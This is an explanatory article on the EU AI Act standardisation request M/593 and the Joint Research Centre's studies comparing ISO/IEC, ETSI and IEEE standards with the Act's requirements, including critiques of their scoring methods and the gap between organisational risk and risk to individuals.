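# The Joint Research Centre's analyses of AI standards and the EU standardisation request M/593

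## What the Commission asked for and why existing standards had to be assessed

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its most detailed obligations concern high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act leaves the engineering detail to technical standards. On 22 May 2023, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the legal text, the European Commission asked CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, to write these standards. The request's formal name is Implementing Decision C(2023) 3215, and iTeh's online standards catalogue lists it under its short name, *M/593*.

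Before and after that date, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science and knowledge service, published studies that compared existing AI standards with the Act and described what the new standards should contain. The studies' influence on the request is harder to establish than their findings, partly because some of the officials responsible for the Act helped to write the studies.

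### General requirements in the law, detail in the standards

Since 1985, EU legislators have regulated product safety by writing "essential requirements", which set an objective, and leaving the technical means to harmonised standards. These are European standards that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. They are voluntary. *AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021), the first of the JRC studies, explains that a company may use any other technical solution to show compliance.

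Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the legislators left open which metric to use and what figure to meet. The choice of metric can matter a great deal. In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, a comment for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) gives the example of cancer diagnosis, where a system can score well on statistical accuracy and still miss many patients who have the disease.

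A provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and places it on the market, gains a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard. Under Article 40, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, authorities must presume that the system meets the Act's requirements to the extent that the standard covers them. For example, following a standard on logging creates no presumption that a provider has met its duties on human oversight. The European Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity.

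The presumption also depends on a formal act by the Commission, taking effect only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. CMS's *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary of the request, overstates this by describing the presumption as attaching by default to standards that the Commission has mandated. Once the reference is published, the Court of Justice regards the standard as part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and to check the final text.

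### From draft request to Official Journal

The procedure follows the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex). Before adopting a request, the Commission must notify interested organisations. The Commission issued its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) on 5 December 2022, with comments due by 3 January 2023. It must also consult the standards bodies, the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, and a committee of member-state representatives.

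The Commission adopted M/593 on 22 May 2023. Standards bodies are private organisations and may decline a request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced M/593, confirms that CEN and CENELEC accepted it. They had until 22 September 2023 to submit a work programme and until 22 March 2024 to send a first progress report, according to CMS. The standards were due by 30 April 2025, three months later than in the draft request.

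CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that they had set up in June 2021. Danish Standards runs its secretariat, and experts join through their national standards bodies. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which any stakeholder may comment, and later to a formal vote of the national bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, had reached the voting stage in 2026. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the European Commission said that seven of its officials attend the committee as observers, and that they explain the law to the experts but do not vote or draft.

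Once the standards bodies deliver a standard, the Commission assesses it against both the request and the Act. Its checklist requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that are reproducible, and requirements that concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes the reference "without delay". A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications". When it replied to the Ombudsman, it had no plans to do so and had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

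Unlike an ordinary request, M/593 asked for "European standards or European standardisation deliverables" rather than harmonised standards, because the Act had not yet been adopted in May 2023. The Commission had noted in its draft that it might amend the request once the Act was final. CEN and CENELEC were therefore developing standards for a legal text that could still change.

### The ten deliverables and the demands of Annex II

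Annex I of the request lists ten subjects. They are the same in the December 2022 draft and in CMS's summary of the adopted text, and the Commission kept them in 2025.

| Deliverable | Content requested in the December 2022 draft | Article of the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process over the system's whole lifecycle to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | 9 |
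| Data governance and quality | Procedures for collecting and preparing data and for detecting bias; criteria such as representativeness, completeness and correctness | 10 |
| Record keeping | Automatic logging of events, so that the provider can trace and monitor the system | 12 |
| Transparency | Design solutions that help users to understand the output; instructions for use, including the system's limitations | 13 |
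| Human oversight | Measures that the provider builds in or that the user applies; for remote biometric identification, confirmation by at least two people | 14 |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, with metrics that providers can declare | 15 |
| Robustness | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks on training data, on models and on the underlying IT infrastructure | 15 |
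| Quality management | An internal management system for providers, including monitoring after the system is on the market | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | Procedures for checking compliance, by the provider or by a third party, and criteria for the competence of assessors | 43 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no deliverable of its own. In the 2025 decision the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

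The Commission used "accuracy" in a broader sense than statisticians do. In Annex II, it defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treated statistical accuracy as one possible metric among several. Shrishak welcomed the definition, which answered an objection the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had raised in early 2022, but he still found the term misleading.

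Annex II also contains general requirements that apply to all ten subjects. In the December 2022 draft, the standards had to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in order to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission explained the phrase as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, which need not include research still at an experimental stage. Specifications could concern technology, processes or methods, but all had to come with procedures for verification, validation and testing, objectively verifiable criteria, and workable methods for assessing compliance. A guidance document cannot meet these requirements because it contains nothing mandatory for an assessor to check.

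The standards were to be horizontal, applying to high-risk systems in every sector. They could include vertical specifications, for one sector or type of system, where particular risks called for them, and the Commission named human oversight and accuracy as areas where this might happen. The Commission also asked that the standards use common terms, be consistent with standards under existing product safety law, and take into account the costs for small and medium-sized firms.

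The Commission seems to have recognised that fundamental rights are an unusual subject for engineers' committees. It asked CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights, involve civil society organisations, and report on how they had done both. Shrishak was still concerned that standards bodies might have neither the expertise nor the incentive to protect fundamental rights. He also wrote that it was unclear how the Commission would check that the public interest prevailed when some participants had business models that might conflict with it.

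### The attraction of international standards, and the problem with them

Writing all the standards from scratch would not have fitted the timetable. M/593 allowed about 23 months for all ten subjects, while CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) puts the development time of a European standard at roughly three to five years.

Adopting existing international standards was the obvious way to save time. SC 42, a subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, drafts international standards on AI, which JTC 21 may adopt as European standards. Two agreements, signed in Vienna and Frankfurt, set out how the European and international bodies work together. CEN-CENELEC say JTC 21's job includes finding suitable international standards and writing "homegrown" ones where European law or values require it. Adoption also suits companies that sell in several parts of the world,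 which would rather follow one standard than two. CMS doubted that JTC 21 could meet the deadline without heavy use of ISO documents.

The Commission accepted this route in its draft, on condition that the European bodies adapt international standards to the requirements of EU law. This is harder than it looks because, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) points out, existing international work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the individuals whom a system may harm. For example, a bank could manage the risk of losing money through a credit-scoring model well without ever checking whether the model treats some applicants unfairly.

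The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard of December 2023 on how an organisation manages its AI activities, and ruled it unsuitable for meeting Article 17, although its title suggests a natural candidate for the quality management deliverable. The Commission found that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed from those of the Act. JTC 21 made a similar decision in 2024, when it declined to develop its standards on risk management and on trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) attributes that decision to the "specificities of the European context".

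The international standards could still be useful. The JRC expected some security controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family to apply to AI systems, and it thought parts of ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as references. But an existing standard might cover one paragraph of an article of the Act well, another only in general terms, and a third not at all. JTC 21 therefore needed a gap analysis, which compares the standards with the Act requirement by requirement and records what is missing. Without one, it could not have known where adopting an existing standard would save it years of work and where it would have to write a new one.

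### The Joint Research Centre's part

The JRC's legal basis for this work was the standardisation regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which requires the Commission's research facilities to give the European standards bodies scientific input. JRC staff have also helped DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, to monitor the work of JTC 21, and in February 2025 they took part in a review of all the draft standards.

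Four JRC publications matter most here. Nativi and De Nigris surveyed AI standards from ISO/IEC, the European telecommunications body ETSI, its United Nations counterpart ITU-T and the engineers' association IEEE, then examined ISO/IEC and ETSI documents in depth. A second report, listed on a Commission website as the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, covered the IEEE's work. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, analysed the standards that JTC 21 was considering. The 2024 brief describes the characteristics that harmonised standards should have and does not assess existing documents one by one.

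| Publication | Date | Standards examined | Version of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 landscape study, JRC125952 (Nativi and De Nigris) | 2021 | AI standards of ISO/IEC, ETSI, ITU-T and IEEE, with scores for 22 documents | Commission proposal of April 2021 |
| IEEE review, JRC131155 (*Landscape Update*) | January 2023 | IEEE standards and certification criteria | Proposed Act |
| Work plan analysis, JRC132833 (Soler Garrido and colleagues) | 17 May 2023 | Standards under consideration in JTC 21 | Proposed Act, before adoption |
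| 2024 brief, JRC139430 (Joint Research Centre) | October 2024 | No individual assessments; general comparison with ISO/IEC work | Final Act |

These are research publications and do not state official Commission positions. The landscape study carries a notice that its output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission", and another that its mapping does not endorse any standard. The 2024 brief presents its views as purely those of its authors. Soler Garrido and colleagues call their work an independent, expert-based analysis.

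Officials from DG CNECT, the policy department, contributed to the research. Nativi and De Nigris thank three of them for their contribution on the Act's requirements. Two of the three, Tatjana Evas and Salvatore Scalzo, also co-wrote the work plan analysis, as did Antoine-Alexandre André. André's slides, *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, which date from after the political agreement of December 2023, list him in DG CNECT unit A.2, which had been the contact point for the draft request. Publication dates are therefore a poor guide to what the Commission knew and when. Only the landscape study came out before the draft of December 2022. The work plan analysis appeared five days before the Commission adopted M/593, but the officials who helped write it would have known its findings earlier.

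## 2021 to 2022: scoring existing standards and drafting the request

The landscape study began as a task the Commission gave to its own research service, the JRC. The European Commission's *Rolling Plan for ICT Standardisation 2022* (2022) is one edition of an annual list of areas where technical standards could support EU policy. The AI chapter of an earlier edition, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence*, predates the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. In it, the Commission asked the JRC to work with standards bodies on a "standardisation landscape and gap analysis" and to include recommendations for an action plan.

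Nativi and De Nigris published the result in 2021. It was the third version of their study, revised to fit the Act the Commission had proposed that April. They had already discussed AI standards with the policy departments, at a DG CNECT webinar in September 2020 and at a meeting in January 2021 with DG CNECT and DG GROW, the department for the internal market.

### From 140 specifications to 22 documents

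The authors first gathered about 140 specifications from earlier surveys, the roadmaps and websites of standards bodies, and expert groups. Some, such as standards on big data, were only loosely connected with AI. From these, the authors kept about 90 horizontal specifications that dealt with AI-related risks. Each had to contain instructions for engineers, not just define vocabulary as foundational standards do. It also had to be one that companies would apply directly, rather than only through a reference in another standard.

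They matched these 90 standards to the proposed Act mainly by reading abstracts, and they kept every opinion when experts disagreed about a match. This was enough to identify which standards were worth a closer look, but not to determine which part of a requirement a standard addressed, or how fully.

The JRC chose 22 documents for close reading, 16 from ISO/IEC and six from an ETSI group on the security of AI. It selected them by how promising they looked and whether it could get the full text. It left IEEE and ITU-T standards for a later edition and included nothing on biometrics, although it considered this an important topic for the future law. Only five of the 22 documents were finished publications. The rest were drafts, so many of the 2021 scores describe texts that the committees could still change.

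### How a document earned its score

Nativi and De Nigris broke the Act's eight requirements for high-risk systems and their providers into 24 short sub-requirements. Human oversight, for instance, became three: oversight that prevents or minimises risks to health and safety, measures that the provider or the user puts in place, and people's ability to understand the system and, if necessary, override or stop it. They also listed keywords for each requirement. Those for record keeping were "record", "log", "monitor", "control", "data provenance", "input" and "database".

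A program searched each document for the keywords, alone and in combination, took account of where they appeared, and returned them with the surrounding text. Experts then read the document and decided whether the passages were relevant to the requirement. They gave ISO/IEC 24372, an overview of computational approaches to AI, a score of zero because, although it contained many relevant paragraphs, its content would not have helped anyone implement the Act.

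The resulting score measures "operationalisation", which the authors define as turning abstract concepts into measurable observations. For each sub-requirement, a standard *s* scores θ = 1 if it contains any accepted matching text and θ = 0 if it contains none. The score for a whole requirement *k* is the average over its *n* sub-requirements:

O(s, k) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

The standard's total is the average of its requirement scores, leaving out the zeros:

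O(s) = (O(s, 1) + O(s, 2) + … + O(s, 8)) / (number of requirements scoring above zero)

The draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, shows how this works. It matched one of two sub-requirements on data governance (0.5), one of two on technical documentation (0.5), three of four on transparency (0.75), all three on human oversight (1), both on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (1), five of six on risk management (0.83) and both on quality management (1). It matched nothing on record keeping. Its total is therefore

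(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 0.83 + 1) / 7 ≈ 0.797,

which the study prints as 0.79. This was the highest total of the 22. If the authors had divided by all eight requirements, it would have been 0.70.

They left out the zeros to avoid penalising a specialised standard for subjects it was not meant to cover, but this makes totals hard to compare. ETSI SAI 003, on security testing, covered half of one requirement and scored 0.5. ISO/IEC 24668, on managing big data analytics, touched on seven requirements and scored 0.30. A committee could lower its draft's total by adding a short passage on a new subject.

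### Scores that do not follow from the formulas

Some of the printed scores cannot have come from the stated rule. ISO/IEC 24668 scores 0.12 for transparency, but a requirement with four sub-requirements can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The standard's summary sheet lists matches for all four, so it should score 1. Applying the rule to every match on that sheet gives a total of about 0.76 instead of 0.30, level with the second-highest standard in the study. Most likely, the experts gave partial credit for weak matches, which would be sensible, but the formula doesn't allow it.

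The study's table gives ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers, an overall score of 0.58, which the summary sheet rounds to 0.6. However, its five non-zero scores (0.5, 0.25, 1, 0.16 and 0.5) average 0.48. The overall scores in the other 21 rows all follow from the values beside them, so 0.58 looks like a slip. Correcting it would move the standard from the study's medium band, which starts at 0.5, to the low one.

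The definitions include a sub-requirement on measures against feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after sale learns from its own earlier outputs, but the results table has no column for it. All scores for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are 0, 0.5 or 1, as they would be with two sub-requirements instead of three. A document could thus get full marks on this requirement without mentioning feedback loops, which the Commission later named in its draft request.

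### The suitability index and its two sets of weights

A standard can address the right subjects and still be of little use, for example because it is years from completion. Nativi and De Nigris therefore combined the operationalisation total with four other properties in a "suitability index":

S = (w₁ × operationalisation + w₂ × domain generality + w₃ × compliance management + w₄ × type + w₅ × maturity) / m

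Domain generality is higher for horizontal standards. Compliance management reflects whether procedures exist for checking that a product follows the standard, such as tests, inspections or certification. The type of document ranges from a harmonised standard at the top to a technical report, which only informs, at the bottom. Maturity is the stage the document has reached on its way to publication. The divisor *m* is a normalisation factor with no stated value, so outsiders cannot recompute the index.

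They calculated it twice, for officials who have to implement the Act and for companies that develop AI systems.

| Component | Weight for implementers of the Act | Weight for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalisation total | 1 | 1 |
| Domain generality | 0.175 | 2.8 |
| Compliance management | 0.125 | 2 |
| Type of document | 0.25 | 4 |
| Maturity | 0.075 | 1.2 |

The paper describes the second set of weights, for developers, as increasing the last four weights by a factor of four. The printed weights are 16 times larger and exceed the formula's maximum of 1. With these weights, a standard's match with the Act accounts for about 9% of the total weight in the developers' version, compared with 62% in the implementers' version. With a factor of four, it would have accounted for 29%. Of the four added properties, maturity has the smallest weight in both versions, even though the paper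 justifies the developers' weights by developers' need for mature standards.

The high-suitability group was the same under both sets of weights except for one standard, apparently TS 4213. The authors took this stability as a sign that the leading standards were suitable whatever the viewpoint. The test was rather narrow, because the weights of the four added properties kept the same proportions to one another in both versions and only their balance against operationalisation changed.

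### What a match can show

A score of 1 for a sub-requirement means that an expert accepted some text on the subject, not that a company following the text would comply with the law. Draft ISO/IEC 42001 received full marks for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, although it is about how an organisation manages its AI activities. It also received full marks for quality management, but the Commission later ruled the published standard unsuitable for that purpose.

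The results for human oversight depended heavily on the method. Nativi and De Nigris listed no ISO/IEC standard under this requirement when they worked from abstracts, whereas three ISO/IEC drafts scored a perfect 1 when they searched full texts. A full-text search finds material that an abstract leaves out, but a keyword list that includes "risk", "decision", "safety" and "correct" will also find matches in almost any document about AI. Nativi and De Nigris themselves observed that the three drafts gave "mostly a broad guidance" on oversight.

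Readers also cannot check the matches. The study includes the scores and the lists of matched sub-requirements, but it omits the tables that set passages from the standards beside the Act for copyright reasons. It is useful for finding where to look in the standards, which is largely how its authors used it. It gives much weaker support for ranking the standards, and none for claiming that a standard satisfies the Act.

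### Six core standards and the gaps around them

Nine documents scored very high on at least one requirement, and nine did well on suitability from both viewpoints. Six were in both groups, and Nativi and De Nigris called these the core standards.

| Core standard | Subject | Stage in 2021 | Total | Highest-scoring requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance of machine-learning classifiers | Committee | 0.58 (0.48 recalculated) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (1) |
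| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life cycle of AI systems | Preparatory | 0.53 | Risk management (0.83) |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Committee | 0.66 | Transparency; human oversight (1 each) |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Committee | 0.54 | Transparency (1) |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | Governance of AI in organisations | Enquiry | 0.76 | Transparency; human oversight (1 each) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Preparatory | 0.79 | Human oversight; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; quality management (1 each) |

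All six came from ISO/IEC, and none was a finished publication. Two were still at the preparatory stage, before a committee draft. The authors concluded that work on the Act could build on existing efforts.

Coverage was thinnest for record keeping and technical documentation. Only two of the 22 documents addressed record keeping, scoring 0.5 and 0.25, and three addressed technical documentation, each scoring 0.5. The analysis also lists data governance among the weaker requirements because no document scored above 0.5 on it, but 14 documents reached that score. None scored higher because one of the two sub-requirements concerned AI systems that do not learn from training data, and none of the documents covered such systems.

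That was one of three sub-requirements that no document covered:

- data governance for systems built without training a model, for instance from hand-written rules;
- the rule that a high-risk system should have a single file of technical documentation;
- attention, in risk management, to whether children will have access to the system.

The rule on a single file is a legal formality, and an engineering standard seems unlikely to add much to it. The omission of children is more serious, but the sample covered only 22 ISO/IEC and ETSI documents. It did not include a 2021 IEEE standard on age-appropriate digital services, which the European Commission lists in a later edition of its Rolling Plan.

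### The recommendations beside the draft request

Nativi and De Nigris advised the Commission to monitor the relevant standards projects, work with the standards bodies on the gaps, and repeat the analysis regularly. They asked it to pay particular attention to terminology, vertical standards and instruments for checking compliance. They also questioned how far standards on technical documentation were needed, and suggested preparatory research wherever no standard covered a sub-requirement.

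The Commission had a first draft of its request ready on 20 May 2022, according to *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request* (CEN-CENELEC). The draft went to all three European standards bodies, as Frost (2022) reported for ETSI in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC formed an ad hoc group to prepare a response, and the group received so many comments that it scheduled three extra meetings for June. The Commission addressed the 5 December version to CEN and CENELEC alone and told them to consult ETSI, particularly on cybersecurity. Many people outside the Commission therefore had a chance to shape the text between the study and the December draft.

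The study and the European Commission's draft request agree most strikingly on technical documentation. The study found it almost as poorly covered as record keeping, but expressed doubt that a standard was necessary. An annex to the proposed Act already set out in detail what the documentation must contain, and standards under other product laws had not traditionally dealt with the subject. The Commission listed technical documentation among the Act's requirements in the preamble to its draft but omitted it from the ten deliverables, which included a standard on record keeping.

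The JRC's advice could explain this, but so could the European Commission's earlier plans. Before it proposed the Act, the Commission had listed the areas where it expected to need AI standards, and technical documentation was not among them. That list followed the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which had no separate requirement for technical documentation, so the omission may not have been a considered decision. The Commission still left technical documentation off the list in the later Rolling Plan, although the proposed Act by then required it. That edition appeared after the study, so it fits either explanation.

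None of the 22 documents in the study scored more than two out of three for compliance management, and the study anticipated that JTC 21 might write separate conformity assessment standards for the Act. Conformity assessment became the tenth deliverable in the draft request. It would probably have been included without the study, because the proposed Act obliged providers to undergo a conformity assessment, and CEN-CENELEC's business plan of March 2022 had already made the subject one of the main building blocks of JTC 21's work. According to the same plan, the committee was in close dialogue with the Commission about the standards it would need.

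The draft request matches the study more closely on vertical standards. Nativi and De Nigris singled out human oversight as the requirement most likely to need them, because few horizontal standards dealt with it and the right form of supervision depends on the application. A doctor reviewing a scan and an operator monitoring a power grid need different information and have different amounts of time. In the draft, the European Commission required oversight measures for particular systems "where justified", and did the same for accuracy, which the study had not singled out. Again, the idea could also have come from another source, since CEN-CENELEC described AI as "context-bound and domain-specific" and saw this view reflected in the proposed Act itself.

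The study recommended following the international work on AI concepts, and the European Commission asked that the new standards share a set of terms and build on international ones where possible. This similarity adds little to the case that the study influenced the request, because any experienced standards official would have asked for the same.

The draft never cites the JRC. Its footnotes refer to the proposed Act, the Commission's expert group on AI, the agreements with ISO and IEC, and the general guidelines for standardisation requests. The JRC study may still have influenced the draft, because DG CNECT officials had helped to revise the study. But most of the points on which the two documents agree would have come from the proposed Act, or from the Commission's conversations with JTC 21, even without the study.

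A better test is whether the draft reflects findings that only the study made. The draft names none of the six core standards, or any other existing AI standard. It has no specific provision for systems built without training data, for the single documentation file or for children's access, although the European Commission did ask the standards bodies to take account of the rights of persons with disabilities. If the drafters had worked through the study's list of gaps, the draft should contain some trace of it. The advice on human oversight and technical documentation may well have reached them, perhaps in conversation, but the texts of 2021 and 2022 do not show that it changed what they wrote.

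## 2023: expert reviews of the planned standards and the adopted request

Nativi and De Nigris had left the IEEE's standards for a later edition. In January 2023, *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan et al., 2023) reviewed eight IEEE documents, many of them drafts that the IEEE had shared for the review. By then the Commission had circulated its draft request. The ten JRC authors wrote mainly for CEN and CENELEC rather than for the officials drafting the request. Once the request was adopted, CEN and CENELEC would have four months to submit a work programme.

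### How the JRC judged the IEEE documents

Five of the eight documents were standards. IEEE 7000 describes how to build ethical values into a system's design, P7001 sets levels of transparency, P7003 deals with bias, 7010 with effects on human well-being, and P2841 with the evaluation of deep learning. The other three were lists of certification criteria from 2019, which set out the evidence an assessor should look for on accountability, transparency and bias.

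Two experts read each document separately, answered the same questionnaire and then met to agree on a score between 0 and 1 for each relevant requirement of the Act. The score approximates breadth (how much of the article the document covers) multiplied by depth (how thoroughly it covers it). Other experts then compared the most useful documents with the work of ISO/IEC.

| IEEE document | Risk management | Data | Transparency | Record keeping | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Quality management |
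|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 | – | – | – | – |
| P7001, transparency | – | – | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.38 | – | – |
| P7003, bias | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
| 7010, well-being | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| P2841, deep learning | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Accountability criteria | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
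| Transparency criteria | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Bias criteria | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

A dash means that the experts gave no score because the document had little to offer on that requirement.

This test was stricter than the yes-or-no matching of 2021. Each score multiplies breadth by depth, so a document that covers half of an article in half the necessary detail scores only 0.25. Of the 36 scores, 31 match the product of two ratings in steps of 0.25 (0.56, for instance, is 0.75 × 0.75, rounded), so the experts probably used a coarse scale, and small differences between scores mean little.

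Soler Garrido and colleagues advised readers not to rely on the scores alone. For example, the Act has no separate article on bias, so the content of P7003, which addresses bias, is split across five requirements and never scores above 0.60. They still counted P7003 among the three most valuable documents, with IEEE 7000 and P7001.

### What the IEEE could add to the work of ISO/IEC

ISO/IEC's technical report on bias, TR 24027, describes the sources of unwanted bias and ways to measure it but imposes no requirements. Its specification on treating bias, TS 12791, was still "little more than an outline". The IEEE's P7003 was also unfinished, but it already set out steps for finding bias, testing for it and documenting the result. ISO/IEC sorts bias by where it originates (in people, data or engineering), while the IEEE sorts it by the mechanism that produces it, such as omission or skew. The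 reviewers thought developers could use both, and recommended that JTC 21 draw on P7003 for a planned European standard on trustworthiness. JTC 21 has since adopted TS 12791, which appears in ETUC's June 2025 list of the committee's documents.

P7001's first two levels of transparency require documentation, example scenarios and interactive training, while the higher levels require explanations of the system's decisions. The reviewers considered the lower levels a good match for the Act and the higher ones more than it requires. They cautioned that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its result, that the same method can give different explanations of the same case on different runs, and that explanations can worsen automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

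A forthcoming ISO/IEC specification on explainability, TS 6254, catalogued methods without comparing how mature they were. Applying the draft request's definition of the state of the art, the reviewers wanted European standards to also cover simpler and better-tested aids, such as well-calibrated confidence measures. A well-calibrated system is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence.

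P7001 received the highest score in the review, 0.75, for record keeping. The draft gives specific guidance on logging an AI system's decisions, intermediate states and internal events, which investigators need to reconstruct an incident. Existing standards mostly covered software logging in general.

On risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance but contains little that an assessor could check. IEEE 7000 is more prescriptive. A design team consults the people concerned, identifies and ranks the values at stake, turns them into product requirements, and translates these into technical controls it can test. But the process stops at the end of development, whereas the Act requires risk management over the whole lifecycle. The standard also leaves the choice of values to the company, which could follow every step and still give fundamental rights a low priority. The reviewers therefore wanted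 any European version to put health, safety and fundamental rights first.

The reviewers also noted that ISO/IEC 23894 is about "managing risks faced by organizations", and so did not seem intended for the risks of a particular product. They still judged its general procedure to be broadly in line with Article 9 of the proposed Act. The JRC's assessment four months later was more critical.

### The standards JTC 21 planned to use

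*EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a briefing by Werry, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, reports that JTC 21 proposed a road map for AI standards in January 2023. In the work plan analysis, Soler Garrido and colleagues concluded that the international standards under consideration already partly met the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 had planned European standards to fill many of the remaining gaps. They also pointed to other existing standards and suggested broadening the scope of the planned European ones.

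*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) reports the findings on risk management in some detail. Cecilia Panigutti of the JRC co-wrote both that paper and the work plan analysis. *AI Cards*, Skadden's account and the IEEE review together show where the main gaps were.

| Requirement | International documents | Gap | Expected remedy | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk has no necessary link to harm to individuals | European standard on risk management, with a catalogue of risks | Golpayegani and colleagues; IEEE review |
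| Record keeping | ISO/IEC 42001 | Logging is only an optional control | European standard on trustworthiness | Werry and colleagues |
| Bias | ISO/IEC TR 24027, TS 12791 | One has no requirements; the other had barely begun | European standard on trustworthiness, drawing on IEEE P7003 | IEEE review |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792 | Specific items that the instructions for use must contain | ISO/IEC 12792 or a European standard | IEEE review |
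| Human oversight | ISO/IEC TS 6254, TS 8200 | Few mature methods for interpreting outputs; little on controlling the system | European standard on trustworthiness, at least for explanations | IEEE review |

The finding on record keeping is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the subject but falls short of the law. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to log events automatically, while under the standard a company may decide that its risks do not call for logging. The JRC expected JTC 21 to cover the subject in its trustworthiness standard, but iTeh's catalogue now lists a separate draft on event logging under M/593.

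On accuracy and robustness, the IEEE review found more technical detail in ISO/IEC TS 4213 and the ISO/IEC 24029 documents than in IEEE P2841, including more help with choosing metrics. JTC 21 was also working on the accuracy of language-processing systems, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public website on standards and quality. Such a project fits the draft request's provision for system-specific accuracy measures.

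The plan included no standard for technical documentation, which Golpayegani and colleagues attribute to the topic's omission from the draft request. They thought Article 11 needed such a standard, whereas Nativi and De Nigris had doubted it in 2021. Three of *AI Cards*' seven authors worked at the JRC, so the Commission had no single JRC view to follow on this point.

### Risk to an organisation and risk to people

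The most serious objection concerned the meaning of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that risk in this sense need not involve harm to individuals. Partly for this reason, the work plan analysis found that the requirements in ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 would not help a provider comply with the Act's risk management rules.

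*AI Cards* uses the example of software that supervises students during exams. Suppose such software monitors 200,000 exams a year and wrongly reports 200 students, one in every thousand, for cheating. Handling each complaint costs the provider €50, and correcting the fault would cost €100,000.

A provider looking at its own objectives would compare the €10,000 a year that complaints cost it with the price of the repair. It might reasonably accept the errors and spend the money preventing a data breach, which could drive customers away. The 200 students matter in this calculation only through the complaints, lawsuits or bad publicity they cause.

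An assessment under the Act starts with the students, who may lose a grade or a university place, and must also consider which students are affected. If students with dark skin sit 10% of the exams but make up half of those wrongly reported, the software wrongly reports them in one exam out of 200, compared with one in 1,800 for everyone else. The low cost of complaints does not reduce that harm. The provider would have to look for ways to lower the error rate, test the software on different groups of students, and design it so that a person can review a recording before anyone accuses a student.

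A company could reach the same result with ISO/IEC 42001 by making the protection of students one of its objectives, but the standard does not require this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore describes the difference as conceptual and not just a matter of which topics the standards cover: ISO/IEC 42001 addresses risk to the organisation, while JTC 21's draft on quality management, prEN 18286, addresses risk to people outside it.

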